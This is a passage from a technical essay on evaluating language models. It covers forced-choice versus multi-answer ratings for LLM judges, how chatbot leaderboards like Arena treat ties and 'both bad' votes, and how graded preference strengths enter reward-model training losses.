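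Guerdan and colleagues could measure $\beta$ for the judges because the judges had answered in both formats. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. When the judge with the lowest $\beta$ called a summary not fluent, it would also have accepted "fluent" as reasonable one time in ten, compared with more than half the time for the judge with the highest. Two judges can therefore give the same forced verdicts but differ widely in how often they would also accept the other answer.

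They could not measure $\beta$ for people because the datasets contained only forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets. They tried a range of $\beta$ values taken from the judges, applied one value to all the items in a task, and calculated which options people would have accepted. The tables in the appendix also simplify the result by reassigning a share $\beta$ of the negative votes to "positive" alone, when those raters should accept both options. This gives the right share for the positive option but understates the share of raters who accept the negative one.

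The judges then had two tasks, content filtering and prevalence estimation. For filtering, the measure was how often a judge agreed with the human raters on whether to keep or remove an output. For prevalence estimation, it was how close the judge came to the human raters' estimate of the share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity. Both tasks need a threshold $\tau$, the share of raters who must consider the positive label reasonable before an item counts as positive. A cautious website might set $\tau$ at 10%, and one reluctant to delete anything might set it at 80%.

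### What forced choices did to the selection

Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. The comparison of response sets used mean squared error, which is based on the difference between the share of people who accept each option and the share of judge ratings that accept it.

The harm from forced choices varied by task. In one inference task, a standard forced-choice measure selected the judge that best estimated prevalence. For the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened with the human $\beta$ set to zero, so a forced choice can mislead even when it hides no doubt in the human ratings,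 as long as it hides some in the judges' ratings. In another example, from lguerdan's code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, o3-Mini, ranked fourth under the forced-choice method.

An evaluator who has only forced choices can get better results by comparing the full split of votes instead of the majority label. A judge that answers Yes 60% of the time then gets credit for being close to a human split of 55% to 45%. In the experiment, the best measure of this kind did nearly as well as response sets until the human $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. But the advice on which measure to use is inconsistent. The August 2025 version recommends the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes depending on whether it is measured from the human votes to the judge's or the reverse. Its main text and appendix differ on which direction works.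 lguerdan recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions.

A better remedy is to ask some raters both questions. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 paired ratings (200 according to the appendix), each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with $\beta$ fully known. A sample this small can be enough because it is used to estimate only one number per task. If 65 of 100 raters vote No and 15 of those also accept Yes, an estimated 50% consider Yes reasonable, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the uncertainty in $\beta$.

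The correction can be wrong because it assumes that $\beta$ is the same for every item. In a collection of comments that all received 35% Yes votes, half might be like the comment with 30% of raters undecided and half like the one with nobody undecided. The average $\beta$ would then be about 0.115, and the correction would put every comment at 42.5%. A filter set at 40% would remove them all, though half should stay. Real collections probably mix clear items with doubtful ones, but the experiment could not reveal this problem because its simulated raters had the same $\beta$ throughout each task.

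Forced choices lose information whenever some raters accept more than one answer. This follows from the theorem, which does not depend on these simulations. How much the loss matters in practice is less certain, because the 31% figure assumes that people's $\beta$ falls in the same range as the judges'.

Collecting response sets from people would also bring new problems. A rater who wants to finish quickly could mark everything, and raters may differ in how readily they decide that an answer "could reasonably apply". On the first problem, lguerdan replies that forcing a single answer only hides the uncertainty. That is right when a rater is honestly unsure, but it does not help with a careless one. Simulations are more relevant to careless raters, because errors in the response sets hardly changed the ranking of the judges. But those errors were unrelated to the differences between judges,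 and errors that favour one judge's habits could still change the ranking.

Marking every reasonable answer could take raters more or less time than a forced yes or no. lguerdan suggests that marking both options may be easier than struggling to choose one, whereas a long list makes raters consider each option separately. Clearer tasks also save effort. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on a task that left room for doubt.

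### The argument for pass/fail labels

Some practitioners prefer to remove the middle options. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), published on the engineer Hamel Husain's website, hamel.dev, argues that a middle grade lets raters hide their uncertainty and avoid hard decisions. It adds that raters are inconsistent in choosing between neighbouring grades such as 3 and 4, that scales need larger samples to show a difference, and that pass/fail decisions are faster.

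The theorem matters for the claim about uncertainty because, when the 30% of raters who are undecided in the toxicity example have to choose, the evaluator sees the same votes as from a group with no undecided raters. The forced choice hides the uncertainty more than a middle grade would, since many 3s at least show that something is wrong.

Forcing a decision may still make the rater think harder, which is sometimes enough to settle an item. A rater who is unsure about a maths solution because they skipped the last line can go back and check it. Only one answer is then reasonable, so the forced choice loses no information. But nobody can tell from the words alone whether "Well done, genius" was meant kindly. A rater who must decide will guess or follow a habit that the judge may not share.

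To track gradual improvement, hamel.dev suggests replacing one broad grade with several narrow checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer. Narrow checks are a way to specify the task fully, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend whenever possible, so the two sides largely agree here. A team can also write rulings on doubtful cases into its instructions, such as that a sarcastic compliment counts as toxic. Full specification works less well for a quality like helpfulness, where the checks may leave out part of what people care about.

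hamel.dev's claim that scales need larger samples is weaker, and the site gives no data for it. If raters' impressions of quality follow a bell curve and raters use well-placed thresholds consistently, pass/fail labels need about 45% more items than a five-point scale to detect the same small difference in average quality. Scales need larger samples only if raters use the extra grades so inconsistently that this advantage disappears.

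However, when both answers seem reasonable, pass/fail labels record which way the rater leans, and response sets do not. With two options, marking every reasonable answer amounts to using a three-grade scale of Yes, both and No. The "both" grade leaves out the rater's leaning, as "borderline" does in the constructed example.

A forced choice shows which way a rater leans, which helps in finding the better of two answers. But to decide whether enough people could reasonably object to a comment, the evaluator needs to know which raters would accept Yes at all, and a forced No doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted Yes. Asking raters both to choose one answer and to mark every reasonable one sorts responses to a yes/no item into four categories: only Yes, both but leaning Yes, both but leaning No, and only No. This differs from a confidence report because a rater can be quite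 sure that both answers are reasonable.

### Near misses and misunderstandings

On a scale with several grades, some disagreements are more serious than others. Two raters who give a sentence 2 and 3 for grammar may just set the boundary between those grades slightly differently, while a 1 and a 4 suggest that one of them has misunderstood something. A simple count of matching labels scores both cases the same.

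Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, call a label one level away from the official answer a boundary error and a label two or more levels away a conceptual error. They also try to divide each kind of error into a part that people share because the task is ambiguous and a part that comes from the model.

The study used four tasks from education research: sorting learning objectives into six levels, classifying tutors' moves in maths dialogues, rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, and grading the grammar of sentences by second-language learners. For each task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items that already had established labels, using several kinds of prompt. Two graduate students in education labelled 40 of the items per task, using the same instructions as the models.

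If people make boundary errors at a rate $h$ and the model makes them at a rate $m$, the part of the model's error rate that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task is

$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m.$$

Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model, and apply the same formula to conceptual errors. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. It made fewer errors attributed to the model, while errors attributed to the task differed by less than 1%. Better prompts had a similar effect. They conclude that better models and prompts do little to reduce errors from ambiguity in the task, so a cheap test with a simple prompt could show how much improvement is possible.

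But the formula itself produces much of this pattern. Suppose people make boundary errors on 10% of items, a weaker model on 30% and a better model on 20%. From the weaker model to the better one, the part attributed to the task falls from 7.5% to 6.7%, and the part attributed to the model falls from 22.5% to 13.3%. The formula uses only the error rates, not whether people and models erred on the same items, so the split would be the same even if every error the better model avoided had been on an ambiguous item. If a model makes as many errors as people do, the formula still attributes half of them to the model.

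Comparing the tasks is more informative, but it also needs care. People were least accurate when rating how far teachers built on students' remarks, though most of their errors there were boundary errors. Optimizing the prompt with 200 labelled examples substantially improved the models' accuracy on this task. People were most accurate on the tutors' moves, but their errors there were mainly conceptual, and prompting helped the models very little. This fits the idea that examples can teach a model where a boundary lies but cannot correct a confused concept.

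There are only four tasks, however, and their scales have different numbers of levels. If someone labelled at random, two-thirds of their errors would be just one level off on the three-level scale for teachers' replies, compared with half on the four-level scale for tutors' moves, so the number of levels may explain part of the difference between the tasks. The distance between two labels also means little unless the categories have a real order, and grades of grammar have a clearer order than types of teaching move.

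Xu and colleagues still rely on a single official label for each item, and they acknowledge that such labels may not exist for complex psychological concepts. Response sets would help by showing whether an annotator who chose a different grade would also accept the official one. If the official grade is 3 and an annotator gives 2, there may be no error if they would also accept 3, whereas an annotator who accepts only 2 disagrees about where the boundary lies.

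Boundary errors are not always less harmful than other errors. They matter less when a researcher averages many grades, because being one level off moves the average only a little. But if a developer keeps only answers that score 4 or more, giving a 3 to an answer that deserves a 4 removes it from the data.

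## Votes for a tie on chatbot leaderboards

Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) can vote for reply A, reply B, a tie or "both bad". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanies a release of 140,000 conversations from 2025 that includes all four kinds of vote. Unlike a tie, a "both bad" vote also indicates how good the replies are.

Arena tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure which answer is better. Voters who follow this advice click "tie" only when they find the answers equally good, but an unsure voter can still click it.

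Ties are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes and found that 30–40% of the votes in each were draws, with the rest split evenly between wins and losses. (These are separate from the ties between models that Arena shows as a "rank spread", which reflect statistical uncertainty about each model's rank.)

A tie also affects the next comparison if the visitor continues the conversation. After a win, two new models both continue from the winning reply. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model continues from the previous reply on its side, so the two start from different text. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data came after an earlier vote in the same conversation.

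### Dropping ties or splitting them

Suppose chatbots A and B meet in 100 battles. A gets 40 votes, B gets 20, and the other 40 votes are for a tie. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, odds of $x$ to one correspond to a lead of $400 \log_{10} x$ points.

Suppose that out of 100 votes, A wins 40, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. If we drop the ties, A's odds of winning are two to one, and it leads by 120 points. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* drops ties when it calculates head-to-head win rates. If we count each tie as half a win for both sides, A has 60 wins and B has 40, so A leads by only 70 points. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), which ranks systems by having an LLM judge compare the files they produce, counts ties this way.

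Each method amounts to a guess about how the 40 undecided voters would have voted if forced to choose. Dropping their votes gives the same result as assuming they would have split two to one for A, like everyone else. Half-wins give the same result as assuming an even split. The result of forced votes could lie well outside this range. If all 40 leaned slightly towards A, A would be 241 points ahead, and if they all leaned towards B, A would be 70 points behind.

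If every pair of chatbots tied equally often, counting ties as half-wins would shrink the gaps between them but leave their order more or less unchanged. The order can change when some chatbots tie more often than others. In this made-up example, X and Y each have 100 battles against the same opponent.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Lead over opponent, ties dropped | Lead over opponent, half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
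| X | 30 | 10 | 60 | 191 | 70 |
| Y | 55 | 25 | 20 | 137 | 108 |

X ranks first if we drop ties, and Y ranks first if we count them as half-wins.

Arena has counted ties as half-wins for at least part of its history. *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face, quotes ranking code that gave each model 0.5 for either a tie or a "both bad" vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move from Elo ratings, which change after every vote, to a Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduced the software behind the later leaderboards without specifying how much a tie counts, but its sample code has no separate step for removing ties, which suggests that they still count as half-wins.

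### Giving ties their own probability

The third treatment is to model the chance of a tie. If $\pi_i$ stands for $\exp(u_i)$, where $u_i$ is a competitor's strength score, the Bradley–Terry chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a parameter $\theta$ of at least 1:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \theta\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\theta\pi_j)(\pi_j+\theta\pi_i)}.$$

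This is a threshold model. The voter forms a noisy impression of the difference between two replies and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than $\ln\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1, any difference is enough and there are no ties. In the example with 40 ties, $\theta$ is 2.45, a threshold of 156 points, and A leads by 85 points.

Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

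The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong competitors tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so there are no ties when $\nu$ is 0. In the example, $\nu$ is 1.41, so equally strong chatbots would tie 41% of the time. In this formula, ties do not affect the ratio of A's wins to B's, so A leads by 120 points, just as it would if we had dropped the ties.

With more than two competitors, Davidson's model no longer gives the same result as dropping ties, because a single $\nu$ has to fit every pair. If all pairs meet equally often, the model ranks competitors by wins plus half their ties. But if each pair had its own $\nu$, the ties would only determine those parameters, and the strength scores would again be the same as with ties dropped. The choice between counting ties as half-wins and dropping them therefore depends partly on whether some pairs tie often for reasons unrelated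 to how close they are in strength.

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models so that the tie parameter could differ between pairs. They calculated it from a small number of values for each chatbot. Among 25 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, the share of ties varied between pairs from roughly 15% to 40%. The extended model matched the observed wins and ties better than the original Rao–Kupper and Bradley–Terry models. However, a model with more parameters should fit better, and the better fit does not explain why some pairs tie more often.

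Two studies from 2026 also model ties directly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* uses Davidson's model to rank language models and describes half-wins as a heuristic. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* can treat a tie as a third category of vote and estimate the chance of each category in a given context, so the chance of a tie can depend on the question as well as on the two models.

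### Equal models or easy questions

If two chatbots are asked for the capital of France, they will probably give equally good answers even if one is far better at everything else. Tang and colleagues suspected that many ties on Arena come from such questions, and tested whether ignoring ties improves ratings.

Their three datasets contained 106,000 battles between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that can interpret images. They used four rating systems that update after every battle, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry. The Elo update for model A is

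$$r_A \leftarrow r_A + K(y - E_A),$$

where $E_A$ is A's expected score, $y$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. If A is 100 points ahead, $E_A$ is 0.64. With $K$ set to 4, a draw costs A 0.56 points and gives B the same amount, so the ratings move closer together.

Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw if the two models had similar enough chances of winning. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring how many predictions were right. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

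Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved prediction accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping updates at random made almost no difference, so fewer updates alone do not explain the gains. Predictions of draws also improved, so the method probably did not become more accurate on wins and losses by becoming less accurate on draws.

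These percentages are relative, and the absolute gains were small. Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% on the search data and from 47.0% to 47.5% on the image data. Always predicting the most common result would be right about 35–40% of the time.

The results also don't show that a leaderboard should discard ties. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed to match players on Xbox Live, gained the least from ignoring ties, and it has a margin for draws much like the threshold in the Rao–Kupper model. Modelling ties may therefore remove most of the harm, although Glicko-2 has no such margin and gained only slightly more. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo gained the most because it does not track how uncertain its ratings are. They did not test a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once, which is less sensitive to the order of the battles.

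To find out why battles end in draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, 48% would on the easiest questions. The most subjective questions led to fewer draws, and the other grades showed no significant difference.

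The draw rate was hardly related to the gap between the models' ratings. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that a draw does not show that two models are equally good.

But Davidson's model also predicts a weak relationship. If equally strong chatbots tie 35% of the time, the model predicts that chatbots 100 points apart will tie 34% of the time, and chatbots 200 points apart 32% of the time. The Rao–Kupper model predicts a larger drop, to 33% and 26%. The flat pattern is therefore evidence against a strong link between ties and equal ability, but it does not rule out a weak one. The ratings of the questions are better evidence that ties depend on what the voter asked.

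Easy questions affect the gaps between chatbots' scores more than their order. Arena picks the models at random, so every model gets a share of easy questions and the ranking can still be right. If ties count as half-wins, a maths leaderboard may show smaller gaps than a creative writing one simply because many maths questions have one right answer and voters call more ties.

### When both replies are bad

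Suppose two chatbots both answer one question correctly and both give a useless answer to another. A voter could reasonably vote for a tie each time. A "both bad" option lets voters distinguish the second case from the first, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use either chatbot.

Pairwise comparisons do not show how good the answers are, and the "both bad" option only partly solves this problem. A voter who finds both replies bad may still vote for A because it is slightly less bad. A vote for A therefore does not mean that A's reply was acceptable, and the share of "both bad" votes can understate how often both chatbots fail.

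Giving each model half a win for "both bad" ignores the voter's rejection of both replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* instead codes a tie as 0.5 and a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. This distinguishes ties from joint failures, but it can mislead anyone who fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the numbers. If A's 0 counts as a win for B, B gets credit for a reply the voter rejected.

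A user in *Human level representation?* suggests treating "both bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. In a Bradley–Terry model, we could add an imaginary competitor that stands for an acceptable answer and beats both chatbots whenever a voter rejects both replies. It would also have to lose some battles, because otherwise its estimated strength would be infinite. We might count a tie as a win for both chatbots over the imaginary competitor, since a voter who thought both replies were bad could have said so. This would also compare the chatbots with a minimum standard, provided voters used the "tie" and "both bad" buttons as intended.

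### Forcing voters to choose

Arena also counts some votes that cannot be ties. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of direct-chat sessions, in which people normally talk to a single model, into battles between two random models. Arena began counting these votes on May 12, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Users can skip the vote, but Arena discards skips, so every counted vote from these battles is for A or B.

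In the example with 40 ties, if the undecided voters all skip, A leads by 120 points in these battles, compared with 70 in ordinary battles, where a tie counts as half a win for each model. If they pick at random, A leads by 70 points in both. Mixing the two kinds of vote could therefore change the gaps even if people's opinions stay the same.

Arena also found that voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, and added a term to its Bradley–Terry model to correct for this. Removing the tie option may have encouraged the bias, because voters who have no preference need some other way to choose. But these battles also appear in the middle of a conversation and involve longer and harder questions, so we can't tell how much of the bias comes from this change.

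Forcing a choice can also add noise. If the 40 undecided voters had to choose and flipped coins, the expected result would still be 60 to 40, but we would need about 70% more votes to estimate it as precisely as when ties count as half-wins. Forcing a choice makes it easier to detect that A is better only if more than about 57% of the undecided voters would pick A.

Some evidence from LLM judges favours forcing a choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examined 3,662 pairs of answers that a judge had scored equally, although one answer was better. When the judge compared the answers directly, it named a winner 98% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Equal scores can therefore hide a useful preference. But the judge gave those scores before comparing the answers side by side, whereas an Arena voter who calls a tie has already compared them and may have no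 preference left to report.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its LLM judge a "no preference" option, on the grounds that forcing a choice between two equally correct or equally incorrect answers would add noise and might make the judge spend longer on them. It also asks about each pair twice, once in each order. But if the two verdicts conflict, it picks a winner at random, which brings back some of the noise the option was meant to avoid.

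Keeping the tie button on a leaderboard also lets analysts decide later whether to drop, split or model tie votes, and check whether the ranking depends on that choice. With forced votes, they cannot tell which voters had no preference. Leaderboard operators could still learn about slight leanings by asking people who vote for a tie which reply they would pick if they had to.

Ties are also useful for testing judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which has added citation markers, source titles or similar signs of evidence, so the right verdict is a tie. If the judge had to choose, a 50–50 split could mean that it ignored the citations or that they swayed it in different directions on different pairs. The study also includes pairs in which one answer is correct and the other wrong, because a judge that called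 everything a tie would pass the first test.

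## Preferences that say how much better one answer is

A vote for reply A on Arena counts the same whether A avoided a dangerous error or just read a little more smoothly. Companies that collect comparisons to train a chatbot often ask raters for preference strength as well, and then have to decide what training should do with it. The comparisons usually go into training a reward model. Let $\Delta$ be its score for the preferred reply minus its score for the rejected one. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, and the standard loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, is

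$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. The only part of the rater's judgment it uses is which reply they preferred, so a grade of how much better that reply is has no effect unless developers change the formula or use the grade to choose the data.

### What became of the grades

In early work on training language models from human choices, people picked the best of four texts, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers instead compared two summaries of a Reddit post. They used a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better, although the scale looks like a measure of preference strength.

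The researchers used these confidence reports to choose among reward models, but not in the training loss. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time, and they tested the models only on labels above that level. They also tried leaving the less confident labels out of training, but found that including them was better, even though they were less useful than the others.

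In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected graded preferences for an early Anthropic assistant. They appear not to have used the grades in training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) cite the work as a source of the plain loss and describe the roughly 160,000 comparisons Anthropic released as recording which reply the rater preferred.

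In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters had to choose one of two replies and then mark it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than a million such comparisons and used the grades in the loss for its helpfulness reward model. Raters again used four grades for Llama 3, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the top two as the same and discarded every pair with a lower grade.

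Discarding the lower grades loses more of the data as chatbots improve. Over the 14 weekly batches of Llama 2 data, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply because raters were more often comparing two good replies.

### A margin or a weight

One way to use a grade is to subtract a margin $m$ from the score gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. The other is to multiply the loss by a weight $d$:

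$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -d\,\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, the plain loss is 0.31. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, and using a weight of 3 instead raises it to 0.94.

The size of the gradient measures how hard training pushes the two scores apart. It is $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ with a margin and $d\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ with a weight. The table gives these values for a pair graded "much better", if that grade means a margin of 3 or a weight of 3.

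| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (model strongly prefers the wrong reply) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

A margin keeps the gradient large until the gap reaches $m$, after which the gradient shrinks, as *APLOT* (2025) shows. But a margin can hardly increase the gradient on a pair that the model already gets badly wrong, because the gradient there is already close to its maximum of 1. A weight of 3 triples the gradient whatever the gap, so it has the most effect on pairs the model gets badly wrong and little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide gap. Wang and colleagues compare weighting to showing the model the same pair several times.

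They also object that a margin can penalize a correct prediction. If raters find a reply much better and the model scores it only 1 point higher than the other, a margin of 3 gives a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.94 from multiplying the loss by 3 instead.

Margins also change what the scores mean. Suppose three out of four raters find A much better than B, and the fourth finds B much better than A. The plain loss is lowest when A leads by 1.10 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 75% chance that a rater prefers A. Giving all four votes a weight of 3 leaves that lead unchanged. A margin of 3 raises it to 3.70, which the same formula would convert to 98%.

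Meta saw a related effect in its reward models. Adding a margin pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the larger margin split them more sharply. *Llama 2* warns that this could affect the chatbot's later training, because the algorithms that use these scores can be sensitive to changes in their distribution.

### How much the grades helped

Meta tested two sets of margins, listed here from the strongest grade to the weakest. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters about which reply was better.

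| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is about half a point overall and at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches for testing, so the standard error of each overall figure is at least about 0.4 points. Meta tested the three models on the same pairs, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, but they are still small.

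Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran a broader comparison. Their annotators rated two replies separately on a five-point scale, then compared them as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences, but let them mark both replies as invalid. The team could therefore use the same prompts and replies to train a reward model on ratings, plain preferences or graded preferences. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, either directly or after training on the helpfulness ratings. The scores are averages over the four categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two replies.

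| Data | Loss | Started directly | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 | – |
| Plain preferences | Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Graded preferences | Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Graded preferences | Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weight raised the score by about a point over the plain loss in both columns, while the margin added nothing in one and 0.3 in the other. Ratings alone did about as well as graded preferences alone. Combining them in two stages worked best, scoring 93.7, and then adjusting the finished model's parameters raised the score to 94.1. When Wang and colleagues derived the preference pairs from the ratings instead, the same two-stage method reached only 92.9, so the collected preferences contributed something the ratings lacked.

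These differences are close to the noise. For each method, the team reported the best RewardBench score among several saved versions of the model, so it used the same test to choose the models and to measure them. When the team removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the test and retrained the 93.7 model, it scored 93.3, a change equal to a third of the gap between the plain loss and the weight. The averages also hide opposite changes in individual categories. With a direct start, the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered the maths and coding score from 97.9 to 94.8.

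The grades made no clear difference to the finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each give or take about 3 points.

### Small differences and unsure raters

A rater may mark A "slightly better" because they are sure the difference is small, such as when A only avoids a typo. They may also choose that grade because they suspect A is much better but can't check a date the answer depends on. Meta's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combines both cases. The reward models were right on only about 55% of those pairs, which could mean that the raters were guessing or that the differences were real but too subtle for the models to learn.

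The two cases call for different losses. When the rater is sure of a small difference, training should put A slightly ahead and stop there. A squared-error loss, $(\Delta - w)^2$ with a small target $w$, does this because it penalizes gaps that are too large as well as too small. A loss with a small margin or a small weight doesn't, because it keeps falling however far A gets ahead.

When the rater is unsure, a small weight makes more sense. Each unsure vote then counts for less, but many independent votes for A can still push the scores far apart. A small target would be wrong because ten unsure raters who all pick A give good evidence that A is better, but no evidence that it is only slightly better.

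Wang and colleagues tried to make the grades reflect how much better one reply was. Their guidelines told annotators to choose "slightly better" only if the replies were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and "much better" if one reply was correct and the other was not. But annotators could also choose "slightly better" based on personal preference, and people might then disagree about which reply was better as well as by how much.

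The final grade for a pair was the rounded average of the three most similar annotations. Three annotations of "better" therefore produced the same grade as one each of "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

Weighting pairs by strength of preference may help partly because the weight reflects confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighting makes training more robust, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the smallest weight. This could explain less of the benefit in their own data than elsewhere, because they dropped pairs whose three annotations were more than two steps apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together these rules remove every pair on which the three annotations disagreed about which answer was better. Any remaining doubt would have to come from annotations they had set aside, or from mistakes that all three annotators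 made.

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives a more direct comparison, using a data set in which annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. Adding these stated strengths raised a reward model's RewardBench score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement measures how likely another person is to make the same choice, which is closer to confidence than to the size of a difference. But the stated strengths were at a disadvantage because they had only two levels and the method could learn only from pairs with different labels.

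The evidence on discarding doubtful pairs is also mixed. Stiennon and colleagues lost accuracy when they dropped low-confidence labels, whereas Wang and colleagues scored 93.7 when they dropped pairs with widely differing annotations and 92.7 when they kept them. An unsure labeler may still choose the better answer. When annotators disagree strongly, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or read the prompt differently.

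### Grades as shares of people

Liu and colleagues interpret grades as estimates of how many people would prefer A. They convert each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "B is better", and use the loss

$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now A's score minus B's. If $Z$ is 1 or 0, this is the plain loss. If $Z$ is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A leads by 1.10 points, and training pulls the scores back together if the gap gets larger.

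The theory depends on one assumption, that the average of $Z$ equals the share of people who prefer A, whatever scale the raters use. Suppose that share is 80%. Forced choices satisfy the assumption if 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0. With three levels, 60% of the labels can be 1 and 40% can be 0.5. With five evenly spaced levels, 20% can be 1 and 80% can be 0.75. The average is 0.8 each time, but the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01.

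Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then the same for every scale. They also prove that graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than forced choices. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a type of model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee for performance on new data.

This result is consistent with the constructed example with four impressions, in which three grades supplied less information than two, because the example breaks the assumption that both formats are unbiased. If "borderline" counts as one half, a good answer gets an average label of 0.675, compared with 0.80 under forced yes/no, so at least one format must be biased. The raters in the example always report a lean as "borderline", whereas the theory assumes they report it sometimes as "good" and sometimes as "borderline", in the right proportions.

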